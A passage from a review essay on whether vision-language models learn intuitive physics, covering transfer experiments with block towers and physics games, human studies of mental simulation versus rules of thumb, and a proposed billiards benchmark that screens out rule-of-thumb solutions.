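After training, the model was almost as good as the human experts on the original task (77.9 per cent). It kept a little over half of its gain on the flat towers, where a stack still stands if the weight above each level rests over its support. It kept none of the gain when the stack was in motion. That task is also harder because the player has to judge the effect of the push.

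A high score on the trained task didn't guarantee the same transfer. Han and colleagues trained the model in two stages, first on worked examples of reasoning and then by trial and error with rewards. A version that skipped the examples scored 74.5 per cent on the original stacks, almost as high as the full version, but only 52.0 per cent on the flat towers.

### The same block, starting in a different place

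Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, tested transfer over much shorter distances. Children seem to learn how objects behave partly by handling them, so the researchers expected a model that learned by trying things out to transfer better than one that learned from correct answers. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, another small open model, on one of four tasks with pictures of coloured blocks:

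- judge whether a tower with a misplaced top block is stable
- slide the misplaced top block sideways to the best position
- move a block that lies on the floor beside the tower sideways, to the middle of the tower
- move the floor block sideways and up, onto the tower.

For the moving tasks, the model answers with one or two whole numbers. A move that makes the tower stable earns up to 20 points, with more points the closer it is to the best position. A readable answer that leaves the tower unstable earns between −2 and 0 on the sideways tasks, and an unreadable answer earns −5. In the judging task, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1. The table gives the average scores of the copies that learned by trial and error, with the trained task on the left.

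| Trained on | Judge stability (maximum 1) | Slide top block (20) | Move floor block sideways (20) | Move floor block sideways and up (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.943 | 10.626 | −0.373 | −0.723 |
| Slide top block | 0.788 | 19.999 | −0.152 | −0.535 |
| Move floor block sideways | 0.503 | 0.042 | 19.998 | 3.738 |
| Move floor block sideways and up | −0.264 | 0.750 | 5.396 | 17.313 |

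Each copy nearly mastered its own task. But the copy that slid the top block almost perfectly scored −0.152 when the block started on the floor. Both tasks take one number between −600 and 600 as the answer, and the only difference is that the block has further to go from the floor. A model that had learned how a distance in the picture corresponds to a number would have solved both. A model would average −0.152 if about one answer in twelve were perfect and the rest were very far off.

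Skill transferred better between tasks that used the same pictures. The copy trained only to answer yes or no about stability scored 10.626 at sliding the top block, more than half of the possible points, and the copy trained to slide the block judged stability correctly 78.8 per cent of the time. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues call this transfer slight, which understates the sliding score. Some of the 78.8 per cent isn't transfer, though, because the untrained model was already better than chance at judging stability.

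Some of the failures came from badly formatted answers. The copy trained to move the floor block in two directions scored only −0.264 for judging stability, but 5,770 of its 10,000 answers were unreadable, and 74 per cent of the rest were correct. The same copy often gave two numbers when the task asked for one. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues counted only its valid answers, its score for moving the floor block sideways rose from 5.396 to 12.772.

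Learning by trying things out had no clear advantage over learning from correct answers. Copies trained on correct answers also reached about 20 points on the sliding task and failed when the block started on the floor (−0.256). Training one copy on two tasks in succession didn't help either. A copy of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, practised moving the floor block sideways and then judging towers with a misplaced top block. It still couldn't slide the top block, although the first task had used the same kind of answer and the second the same kind of picture.

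### Knowledge that a model holds but does not use

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also examined the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes a picture. By fitting a simple formula to these numbers, they could read off both how far the top block was out of place and whether the tower was stable. This also worked in the untrained model, and training hardly changed the results. They conclude that the model has the competence to solve the tasks but fails to turn it into performance.

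This is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers point out that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell whether one of these towers is stable. The activations may therefore just preserve what is visible in the image. A formula that recovers the offset from the activations shows that the model still has the information, but not whether it uses it.

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) found that open vision-language models scored near chance on spatial questions about plain shapes, although formulas fitted to the models' activations recovered the spatial information with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. Further training on such questions brought models with about 7 billion parameters up to the level of leading ones. Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models had the ability but couldn't use it to answer. In the block tasks, training also connected the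 information to an answer, but mostly only for the question the model had practised.

Earlier training can also help a model learn a new task faster, even if the model fails the task at first. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that could slide the top block and briefly trained them to judge stability. The model without sliding training needed 25 training steps to reach chance accuracy, while copies that had learned to slide the block from examples exceeded it after five. Part of their advantage was knowing how to format an answer. But after 100 steps, the model without sliding training gave only readable answers and was still less accurate than the previously trained copies.

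The size of the head start depended on how the copies were first trained. After the 100 extra steps, those that had learned from examples judged 77.8 to 84.4 per cent of towers correctly. Those that had learned by trial and error judged 58.8 to 74.9 per cent correctly, and the one with the most practice at sliding blocks did worst. In a separate run of up to 48,000 steps, longer training also eliminated the little transfer Qwen2.5-VL-7B had shown between the two floor-block tasks.

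### ICPRL and the games it had not seen

These were small models trained on a single narrow task. ICPRL used more varied training. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then tested them without further training on the other four games in DeepPHY. They take the gains there as evidence that the system learns the physics of a new environment by interacting with it. The best version has 7 billion parameters and uses a second model to predict whether a move will work. The table compares its percentage of levels or games won with those of random play and untrained models.

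| Player | Kinetix | Pooltool, first shot | Pooltool, 15 shots | Angry Birds | Cut the Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 21.40 | 2.33 | 48.00 | 17.65 | 11.36 |
| Same model, untrained | 13.51 | 23.50 | 26.50 | 20.59 | 9.09 |
| ICPRL | 18.96 | 0 | 71.00 | 47.06 | 21.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 24.10 | 36.50 | 68.00 | 35.29 | 22.73 |
| Claude 4.0 Opus, untrained | 23.20 | 0 | 49.00 | 32.35 | 26.14 |

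Xu and colleagues emphasise the Pooltool result, noting that 71 per cent is more than double the score of strong models such as o3. But o3 did far worse than random play in this game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68 per cent without such training. Several models in DeepPHY that ICPRL's comparison leaves out won more than 71 per cent, including GPT-4o-mini, which repeated one shot.

If the games start from only one or two layouts, as DeepPHY's scores suggest, any training that changes a model's usual shot can change its score a lot. ICPRL's results fit this explanation. The untrained model won 23.5 per cent of its games on the first shot and almost none after that. In every trained version of this size, nearly all the first-shot wins disappeared, but the score after 15 shots rose to between 60 and 71 per cent. One of these versions was trained only on I-PHYRE, where the task is to remove blocks,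 which seems unlikely to teach a model about spin on a billiard table. The loss of first-shot wins suggests that the model had changed its usual opening shot. It isn't in itself a sign of poor understanding, because potting the nine-ball on the first shot is mostly luck.

The predicting model raised the Pooltool score only from 69 to 71. It should have helped more if the system had learned the physics of billiards.

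None of the 24 trained versions matched random play in Kinetix. The best scored 19.45 per cent, and training the smallest model on I-PHYRE alone roughly halved its score, from 16.22 to 8.20 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the fine control that the game's motors require, whereas the other games mostly involve the motion of whole objects. They may be right, but that would mean the skill is limited to the kind of scene the model trained on.

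Angry Birds gives much better evidence of transfer. The trained system passed 16 of the 34 levels, compared with six for random play and seven for the same model before training. A gap as large as that between 16 and six would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The gain seems to come mostly from training on PHYRE, which makes sense because one ball there has to set off a chain of collisions, much like a bird in Angry Birds. Versions of the model trained only on PHYRE passed 13 to 15 levels, while those trained only on I-PHYRE passed eight or nine.

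This comparison is still uncertain, because sixteen levels is the best result of 24 versions and the score for random play is imprecise. The pictures may also have differed, since Xu and colleagues describe the Angry Birds screenshots in ICPRL as annotated and those in DeepPHY as raw. Labels on the objects could have helped the trained models, and the untrained models may not have had them.

The trained system had more modest success in Cut the Rope. It solved nearly twice as many levels as random play and more than twice as many as the untrained model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.0 Opus solved more without such training.

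### No transfer between the two training games

Xu and colleagues also trained some versions on PHYRE alone and others on I-PHYRE alone, then tested each on unseen puzzles from both games, allowing ten attempts. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model without the predictor, trained by trial and error.

| Player | PHYRE (%) | I-PHYRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 10.80 | 53.33 |
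| Untrained | 10.10 | 32.42 |
| Trained on PHYRE | 40.00 | 28.89 |
| Trained on I-PHYRE | 8.33 | 86.67 |
| Trained on both | 43.17 | 90.00 |

Training on one game slightly lowered the score on the other. Both are two-dimensional worlds where balls and bars fall, roll and collide, so a general grasp of that physics should carry over between them more readily than to a billiard table seen from above. Training seems instead to have taught a separate skill for each game.

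The answer format may again explain some of this. The two games need different kinds of answer, so a model that strongly tends to give one kind may produce the other badly. A count of invalid answers would help settle this, but ICPRL's published results don't include one. The version trained on both games did better on unseen games than the versions trained on one, and Xu and colleagues conclude that variety produces a more general skill. In Pooltool and Cut the Rope, however, the version trained on both games led the PHYRE-only version by three points or less.

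Even in I-PHYRE, which it trained on, the full system's success came mostly on later attempts. It solved 13.12 per cent of the test puzzles on the first attempt, less than random play (23.33) and much less than the untrained model (32.42). A model that had learned to predict when a ball would reach a gap should have done better on its first try. The system seems to have learned how to continue after a failure, which was the aim of the training. This may include learning from what went wrong, but it may also be a habit of varying the answer, which would help in any game that allows many attempts.

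In PHYRE, training raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt from 0.67 to 14.92 per cent, while random play solves 1.50 per cent. The model clearly learned something about how to respond to a new picture, at least within the same kind of puzzle.

### What each design can separate

In Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' study, two tasks share pictures but ask different questions, and two share a question but use different pictures. This design can show whether a skill fails to transfer because the question changed or because the pictures did. The researchers trained each copy of a model on only one or two tasks, and the answers needed only one step, so the study can't show how far skills would transfer in a larger model with more varied training. They also compressed the models and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

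ICPRL tests transfer between less similar games and could in principle show that training in one game helps in a quite different one. But it compares a trained model with an untrained one, and the two differ in everything the training taught, including format, persistence and physics. It lacks a control model that gets the same training without the physics.

*SeePhys Pro* (2026) includes a control of this kind for written physics problems with diagrams. It trains one copy of a model normally and another "blind", with every training picture replaced by a black one and everything else unchanged. A blind copy can still learn the answer format, and in a game it could learn which moves succeed most often, as PHYRE's memorising program did, but it can't learn how the layout of a scene determines what happens. If a blind version of ICPRL also won about 70 per cent of its Pooltool games, the gain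 there would not have come from the scenes in its training. The comparison would be more interesting in Angry Birds. If a blind copy stayed near seven levels, practice with PHYRE's falling balls would probably have taught the sighted one something about collisions.

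## Do people solve these games by simulation or by rules of thumb?

Criticizing a model for playing by rules of thumb implies that there is a better way to play and that people use it. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether people do. Some think people imagine how a scene will unfold, much as a simulator computes it. Others think people mostly use shortcuts, in which case a model that uses one may be playing much as a person does.

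### A rough simulator in the head

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental process that works like a video game's physics simulator but is less exact. In one experiment, people saw towers of blocks and judged whether each would fall, and in which direction. In another, they saw red and green blocks on a table and judged whether more red or green blocks would fall off if something struck the table at a marked point.

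One model of a human player starts from a rough estimate of where each block lies and simulates how the blocks will move. It repeats this from slightly different positions, because nobody sees positions exactly, and counts how often the tower falls. If the tower falls in seven runs out of ten, the model's estimate of the chance of a fall is 70 per cent. The same model fitted people's answers in five tasks, including some of their illusions.

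A player who understands physics perfectly can still misjudge a tower by misperceiving where its blocks are. Suppose a standing tower has three joints, and at each one the blocks above would topple if they lay 1 millimetre further out. If the player's estimates of position have a typical error of 3 millimetres, any one joint will be past its limit in about 37 per cent of the player's mental simulations, and at least one of the three will be past its limit in about 75 per cent. The player will therefore expect the tower to fall.

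### How people play Virtual Tools

Predicting a fall is easier than choosing a move. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied how people choose moves in Virtual Tools, a puzzle game in which the player drops a tool into a scene to get a red object to a goal. Each of the 94 people they recruited online played 14 levels and could give up on a level after two minutes. On average, people solved 81 per cent of the levels, and success rates ranged from 31 per cent on the hardest level to 100 per cent on the easiest. They needed 4.5 attempts per level, so people don't usually solve such puzzles on the first try either.

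The solver that Allen and colleagues built to imitate these players works in three steps:

1. It picks an object that can move and considers placing a tool above or below it.
2. It runs the placement four times in a simulator with slightly random collisions, and scores how much closer the red object gets to the goal than it would have without the tool.
3. It shifts its next guesses towards placements that did well, either in the simulator or in a real attempt.

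It makes a real attempt when a placement scores well enough. If five placements have not produced one, it plays the best so far.

The solver needed 4.24 attempts on average, close to the human figure, and it tended to struggle on the levels people found hard (its solution rates and theirs had a correlation of 0.86). Removing any one of the three steps made the match with people significantly worse. A neural network that practised on 4,500 random levels but did no simulation solved levels at a rate barely above chance. Allen and colleagues then tested 50 new people on ten new levels without adjusting the solver, and the correlation rose to 0.95. But on those levels, removing the third step made no reliable difference, so the evidence that people learn from each miss is weaker than the evidence that they simulate.

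The first step is a rule of thumb, in effect "put the tool where it can touch something that moves". Li and colleagues suspected that their picture classifier had learned a similarly broad rule in PHYRE. If the solver is a fair model of people, human players use a rule to decide which moves to consider and simulation to choose among them.

People also used knowledge that the solver lacks. In one puzzle, a tool's close fit with a hole hints at the solution. Many people notice this quickly, but the solver succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Human habits did not always help. In a level where the player must tip a ball out of a container, many people tried to knock the container over from above, while the solver soon found that pushing from below was easier.

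Allen and colleagues found no sign that people learned the game's physics as they played. A version of the solver that worked out the objects' weight, friction and bounciness from its failed attempts matched people about as well as one that didn't. The players apparently already knew enough physics and only needed to find the right move.

### Catching a ball without predicting where it will land

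A good fielder in baseball runs to where the ball will come down, which looks like prediction. It need not be. Take a ball flying straight towards the fielder at horizontal speed *v*, with no air resistance, which will be in the air for a time *T*. At time *t* its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *v*(*T* − *t*). For someone standing at the landing point, the angle α at which they look up at the ball satisfies

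tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / 2*v*

so tan α grows at a steady rate. If the ball is going to land behind the fielder, it grows faster and faster, and if the ball will drop short, it slows down. A fielder who runs so as to keep the rate steady will reach the right place without ever working out where that is. The physicist Seville Chapman described this in 1968. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, objected that people are poor at judging acceleration. They proposed instead that fielders run so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line, which is easier to see.

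Both methods are very good rules of thumb. In the formula, tan α still grows at a steady rate when gravity is weaker, only more slowly, so the first rule works as well on the Moon as on Earth. Halving gravity would therefore reveal that a player had memorised launch angles, but not that a fielder was using this rule.

The rule requires the fielder to watch the ball and move while it is in the air. An Angry Birds player can't use this rule because they have to choose the angle before the bird leaves the slingshot.

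### Right with a bucket, wrong with a pencil

Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested people in a situation where the fielder's rule fails. Students watched a ball swing on a cord. In one task, a knife cut the cord at a marked point, and the students had to move a bucket to catch the ball. In another, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. In both tasks, the ball vanished once the cord was cut, so they had to predict its flight.

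The students' average answers matched a model that used the correct equations of flight and allowed for some uncertainty (correlations of 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing). The model also predicted the direction of their errors, such as placing the bucket too near the middle of the screen. Simple wrong rules, such as that the ball drops straight down, fitted the averages much worse. But one of the wrong rules described eight of the 32 individual students better than the correct physics did.

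Smith and colleagues then gave the same students drawings of the pendulum and asked them to sketch the ball's path. Only seven of the 32 drew paths that were roughly right. In a further experiment, other students watched the pendulum move before they drew. This gave them a better idea of the ball's speed but did not lead them to use better physics.

So the same people look competent or confused about the same physics, depending on how they are tested. The vision-language models in the earlier sections tended to show the opposite pattern, doing well on written projectile problems and badly at Angry Birds. Using only one form of test would give a misleading picture of either group.

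Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, see an earlier version of the pendulum experiment as a problem for the simulation theory rather than support for it. If people have the right physics in their heads but use it only for some questions, the theory predicts little until someone can say in advance which questions those are. They also point out that people make systematic mistakes about which way a balance beam will tip, even though a balance beam is a kind of block tower, which people are supposed to be good at judging.

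A common reply is that the older experiments used unnatural materials. *Tangled Physics*, a study of how people reason about knots, reports that moving scenes, familiar settings and tasks that call for an action have reduced or removed many of the classic errors. This helps explain the errors people make with pencil drawings, but people can still make mistakes in real settings. Davis and Marcus retell a story by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver, who once set off across a harbour with three people's lead weight belts and sank at once, although she knew what the belts were for. Xu and colleagues reported a similar problem in models that could describe the physics but not act on it.

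### Judgements that no full simulation would give

Davis and Marcus also argue that simulation is often the wrong tool. If you shake a closed box of objects, you know they are still inside. A simulator would have to compute every collision to reach that answer, with more work for each added object, while the rule "things in a closed container stay there" gives it at once.

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) raises a sharper objection. Sixty people watched clips, less than a second long, of a pink ball falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the ball. They rated the chance that the pink ball would end up on the grass. On a separate viewing of the same clip, they rated the chance that the cannonball would hit the pink ball and the pink ball would then end up on the grass.

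The longer description cannot be more likely than the shorter one, because every case that fits the longer one fits both. People nevertheless rated the longer one 44.7 per cent likely on average, and the shorter one 37.4 per cent. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A person who imagined the scene 100 times and counted how often each description fit could not make it. The mistake appeared again in a second group of 180 people, 120 of whom saw the question worded differently, and to varying degrees in three new kinds of scene, including a still picture of a block tower.

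Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people may simulate only the objects the question brings to mind. The short question doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people leave it out. Let *h* be the chance that the cannonball hits, *a* the chance of grass after a hit, *b* the chance of grass without one, and *s* the chance that a person includes the cannonball. The answer to the short question is then

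*s* × [*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*] + (1 − *s*) × *b*

and the answer to the long one is *ha*. Suppose *h* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.05. The long question gets 72 per cent. With *s* at 0.87, the value that fitted people best, the short one gets 64 per cent, and the fallacy appears. If everyone included the cannonball, the short question would get 73 per cent.

This explanation predicts that the fallacy should depend on the layout. Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 layouts and found that it did. In the four layouts that resembled the original clips, people rated the long description 9 points higher. Across all 15, they rated it about 6 points lower, as logic requires. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also found the error in some new tasks but not others.

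But the reply covers only part of the evidence. Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball scene, and it is less obvious what a person would leave out of a still block tower. People also made the error in a few layouts where the model predicted almost none. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) adds that people also lose track of which object is which and predict events in the wrong order.

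Researchers still disagree about whether people solve these games by simulation or by rules of thumb. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites recent experiments in which people relied on a learned link between what they saw and how they moved, which was good enough for the task but rather inflexible. The question is hard to settle partly because, as Davis and Marcus point out, recent studies of the mental simulator have relied almost entirely on the accuracy of people's answers, and quite different methods can produce the same answers. Benchmark designers face the same difficulty.

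### When a rule of thumb is good enough

Still, the two sides partly agree. Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, and Battaglia and colleagues allowed that people may sometimes use shortcuts. Human players almost certainly do both, so a model should not fail a test of understanding just because it used a rule of thumb.

It matters much more how far the rule holds, and the rules about closed containers and fly balls hold very widely.

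A good player also knows when a rule applies. Davis and Marcus describe an experiment in which people watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and said which of two targets it would reach first. Their answers mostly fitted a simulation. But when the obstacles guaranteed that the ball would reach one target first, people answered sooner than the simulation model did, apparently because they saw that they didn't need to follow the ball.

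The opposite skill is giving up a rule that has stopped working. One player of Virtual Tools first used a tool as a bridge, apparently expecting a ball to roll across it. When the ball didn't move, the player tried launching it instead, and succeeded after several more attempts. In DeepPHY's billiards game, GPT-4o-mini played every shot at medium speed with top spin, regardless of the previous shot's result.

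People don't always use simulation when it would help. Davis and Marcus discuss another problem, in which a narrow glass and a wide glass of the same height are filled to the same level, and people are asked which must be tilted further before it pours. The answer is the narrow one, but 19 of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses got it wrong. Those who imagined tilting them did much better. People used the better method only when something prompted them to, which is a reason to test models with more than one prompt before concluding that they lack an ability.

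### How good are the human scores?

Any claim that models fall short of people needs a sound measurement of people. The numbers of people behind some of the scores in this field vary widely:

| Test | People tested |
|---|---|
| Virtual Tools | 94, then 50 on new levels |
| NovPhy (Angry Birds with changed physics) | 47 |
| Phy-Q (Angry Birds) | 20 |
| DeepPHY, Cut the Rope | 5 |
| DeepPHY, Pooltool and Angry Birds | 2 |
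| DeepPHY, PHYRE, I-PHYRE and Kinetix | no human score |
| BilliardPhys-Bench, DominoBench, VLATIM | none |

Xu and colleagues call their human figures ballpark results, but they also write of a "vast performance gap" between the models and the human player in Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. Two people are too few to measure that gap. Suppose two players pass 60 and 70 per cent of the levels. Their average is 65, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of all players like them runs from about 1 per cent to beyond 100. The interval given earlier for people in Angry Birds, 48 to 79 per cent, allows for luck with the levels but not for differences between players.

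The two players co-authored the benchmark, so they may also have known the games better than a stranger would. Xu and colleagues don't state how many billiards games the two played, or whether they had to choose from the models' 27 moves or could aim freely. If they could aim freely, their perfect score came from a different task than the one the models faced.

The Cut the Rope figure may understate how well people can play. Five crowd workers passed only 41 per cent of the levels on average, although Xu and colleagues say a five-year-old can easily interpret the game's pictures. The workers may have faced a tight limit on moves, or they may not have tried very hard. Bass and colleagues replaced 41 of the 101 people they recruited online because those people failed questions about the instructions, gave implausible answers or could not see every video. Xu and colleagues mention no such checks.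 If their workers were careless, the true gap between people and models in that game is wider than the published one.

More players would make the averages reliable, but a success rate alone still wouldn't show whether a model plays like a person. That comparison requires each player's moves. Allen and colleagues published their players' moves, from which they could see that people aim for the top of the container while their solver goes underneath.

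## How can a benchmark be built so that a rule of thumb cannot pass it?

A physics game benchmark needs more controls than a comparison with people. The table shows which of seven controls are described for DeepPHY (Xu and colleagues), BilliardPhys-Bench (Wang and colleagues), Phy-Q (Xue and colleagues), PHYRE (Facebook AI), VLATIM (Triebel and colleagues), *PoolBench* and *Knowing Is Not Seeing*. A dash means that the description of the test mentions no such control.

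| Test | Random play | Scripted rules | People | Varied layouts | First-try scores | Predictions | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPHY | yes | – | 3 of 6 games | yes, but probably not in billiards | 3 of 6 games | requested, not scored | – |
| PoolBench | – | search program only | – | 50 | yes | – | – |
| BilliardPhys-Bench | – | – | – | 1,000 | yes | scored, but no moves | – |
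| Phy-Q | yes | 4 programs | 20 | 7,500 | levels built for one try | – | – |
| PHYRE | yes | memorised list | – | 2,500 | weigh most in AUCCESS | – | – |
| VLATIM | – | – | – | 6 full levels | – | scored as separate questions | – |
| Knowing Is Not Seeing | – | – | yes | 28 | – | – | – |

Of the seven benchmarks, only Phy-Q has random, scripted and human players. None of them changes the physics, although Gamage and colleagues later changed it in Phy-Q's scenarios. A random baseline matters less for PoolBench, which allows one shot per layout, than for DeepPHY's billiards. PoolBench's search program shows which shots were possible, but not what a simple rule would have scored.

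### Writing the rules down

A scripted baseline takes little work to make. In DeepPHY's billiards the software aims, so the simplest rules are 27 players that each repeat one combination of speed and spin. Running all of them on 100 tables, with up to 15 shots per table, takes at most 27 × 100 × 15 = 40,500 simulated shots and no model calls. In Angry Birds, the obvious rule is to fire flat and hard at a visible pig. Every game should also have a player that does nothing, because some levels can be solved without any action.

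The tester then compares each model with the best rule, which should be chosen on separate practice tables and run once on the test tables. Choosing it on the test tables is an easy mistake that sets the bar too high. For example, if each of the 27 repeating players truly wins 48 per cent of games, the luckiest will win about 58 of 100 varied tables, which would set the bar ten points too high.

Comparing results level by level also helps. If a model and the flat-shot rule pass the same 14 Angry Birds levels, the model is probably doing something close to the rule. If each passes 14 levels but the two sets barely overlap, the model is doing something different from the rule despite the equal scores.

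### Keeping the levels that the rules fail

A baseline only measures how well a rule of thumb scores, so the tester has to choose levels that the rule fails. To find them, the tester can run the rules and a simulator search on the same large batch of random levels, and keep only the levels where every rule fails and the search succeeds.

Programs that search for working shots already exist. The solver that Razlighi and colleagues used to label their training layouts tries a shot every quarter of a degree at nine powers, and prefers one that still works when the power changes slightly.

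If the tester throws out every level that the rules of thumb can solve, those rules score zero on the remaining levels, so a model that beats them there has achieved very little. A fair comparison needs rules that the tester did not use for screening. The tester could write ten rules, screen with five and compare the model with the other five.

Paired levels, like the paired questions that Saha and colleagues and Ferrara put to their models, make it even harder for a rule of thumb to pass. One small change makes the right move in the first level wrong in the second, and the tester counts only the pairs in which a player solves both. Billiards offers many such pairs. *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control* (2026) describes a simulated table on which a program chooses only the direction of a shot. Most positions have more than one good shot, and the good directions mostly shift smoothly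 as the balls' positions change. Sometimes they jump, because a shot that worked before the change now pots the white ball as well. Layouts on either side of a jump make a natural pair.

### A nine-ball test from start to finish

For example, a benchmark could use the end of a nine-ball game, when only the white ball, the eight and the nine are left. A generator places them at random, with the white ball about half a metre from the eight, and draws a circle with a 25-centimetre radius on the cloth. The player must pot the eight and leave the white ball inside the circle in one shot.

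The circle stands for a good position for the next shot, so the player has to control the white ball, the skill that Xu and colleagues found missing in every model. Potting alone would be too easy. For *pix2pockets* (2025), a system that suggests shots from a photograph of a pool table, direct pots were easy, but clearing the table without a foul was much harder.

The player gives a direction in whole degrees, a speed from 0.5 to 4 metres per second in steps of 0.1, and a point to strike on the white ball (top, centre or bottom). The instructions state the sizes of the balls and table and how quickly the cloth slows a ball, since a picture can't show that.

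Rounding the direction to whole degrees would ruin many correct plans, so the simulator tries the named direction and those up to half a degree either side, in steps of a tenth, and plays the nearest one that pots the eight ball. This tolerance does little for a guesser, because a random direction would still hit the eight ball directly only about one time in 25.

Each layout yields two levels that differ only in where the circle is. The circles don't overlap, so no single shot solves both. Suppose the eight needs a 30-degree cut. If the collision loses no energy, a rolling white ball keeps about 56 per cent of its speed *v*, and on a cloth that slows it by 0.125 metres per second every second it rolls on for

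distance = (0.56*v*)² / (2 × 0.125)

before it stops. That is about 0.45 metres if it arrives at 0.6 metres per second and 1.25 metres if it arrives at 1. With the circles centred on those two points, the aim is the same in both levels and only the speed differs. A player who always hits at the same speed can solve one of them at most.

The search is manageable, at about 14,000 shots per layout. From half a metre, the white ball hits the eight only if its direction is within about 6.5 degrees of the eight's centre. The search covers those directions in steps of a tenth of a degree, with 36 speeds and three striking points. Each shot that pots the eight also shows where the white ball stops, so one search supplies candidate circles for both levels.

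For screening, the tester first runs the obvious rules on a practice batch:

- hit the centre of the eight at full speed
- aim correctly at the nearest pocket, always with the same speed and striking point (108 versions).

Only the first rule and the best two or three versions of the second should be used to screen the real layouts. If all 108 were used, at least one would solve almost any level, and the few levels left would be ones that no ordinary pot can solve.

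The screening leaves out one smarter rule, which serves as a baseline for the models to beat. This rule aims correctly and strikes the top of the white ball if the circle is beyond the eight ball, or the bottom if the circle is in front of it. It picks one of three speeds depending on whether the circle is near, at a medium distance or far.

### How many levels

To detect a gap *d* between two players with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a test needs about

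*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

items for each player. The 7.84 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real gap. For rates of 45 and 55 per cent, *n* is 388. For 30 and 40 per cent it is 353. So 400 pairs, or 800 levels, are enough to detect a ten-point gap in the share of pairs solved. The number falls if both players face the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they differ carry information. If they differ on 30 per cent of them, about 235 will do.

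Existing tests are far smaller. By the same formula, DeepPHY's 34 Angry Birds levels can reliably detect only gaps of about 32 points or more, and PoolBench's 50 layouts only gaps of about 27 or more. *PoolBench* describes its models as largely indistinguishable.

### Which results would count

A model that ignores the circle can solve half of the levels but none of the pairs. Solving even 40 of 400 pairs would therefore show that a model takes the circle into account. It wouldn't show that the model predicts what will happen, because the smarter rule uses the circle too. A model gives evidence of understanding only if it solves clearly more pairs than that rule does.

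Two additions would strengthen the test. Before each shot, the model marks where it expects the white ball to stop, and the tester measures the error. The tester can also change the cloth so that it slows a ball twice as fast, and say so in the instructions. To stop in the same place, the white ball must then arrive √2 times as fast, for example at 1.41 metres per second instead of 1. A model that works from the physics should raise the ball's arrival speed by about that factor.

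If a model chose the same speed for both circles, or if its marks were no more accurate than a fixed guess such as "half a metre past the eight", that would be evidence against understanding. A score near zero would be weaker evidence until the tester had also run a version with the positions given in text.

### Objections to the design

Screening can select levels that only a fluke shot solves. A search that tries 14,000 shots can find solutions that no sensible player would look for. If each shot had a one in 10,000 chance of working through some odd rebound, the search would find at least one such solution on about three layouts in four. Ordinary rules fail on layouts that can be solved only this way, so screening keeps them. The remedy is to require that shots with slightly different directions and speeds also work.

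Adding noise to each shot also helps. In *Computational Pool*, Archibald, Altman and colleagues describe tournaments between billiards programs, including one in 2008, in which the actual shot can differ slightly from the one the program intended. A benchmark could play each chosen shot 20 times with small random errors and record how often it succeeds. A shot that depends on one exact rebound would then score poorly. Noise would also have stopped GPT-4o-mini from repeating the same game exactly, which is how it reached 100 per cent.

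Human volunteers can also check the levels, since a level that none of them can solve probably tests something other than ordinary physical understanding. Xue and colleagues criticise PHYRE on similar grounds, because a player who knows the right physical rule still needs several tries to place the ball precisely. Even when the screened levels are good, scores on them don't measure how often a model would win an ordinary game, so the tester should also publish scores on unscreened levels.

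A deeper objection is that understanding may be nothing more than a rich enough set of rules. The formula for how far the white ball rolls is a rule, and a program containing it would solve most of the pairs. Xue and colleagues come close to this view when they call the strategic rules in the scripted programs highly general, although they discourage hard-coded rules that apply only to Angry Birds.

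The objection is correct that no test can exclude every rule, but a test that excludes rules up to a certain complexity is still useful if the tester says which ones. Beating a fixed shot is a different achievement from beating correct aim with three speeds, and a reader can judge each. A test can also distinguish the formula from cruder rules by changing the cloth's friction, because the formula includes friction and still works when it changes.

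If the tester discards four layouts in five, finding 400 usable ones takes 2,000 searches, or 28 million simulated shots. At a hundredth of a second per shot, that is about 78 hours on one processor. Having three people try each of the 800 levels for half a minute takes another 20 hours of their time in total. Running the models may be the cheapest part. In WorldLeague, a recent robot benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.92 per task for about 94 calls. At the same price per call, one call for each of the 800 levels would cost about $230.

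### WorldLeague

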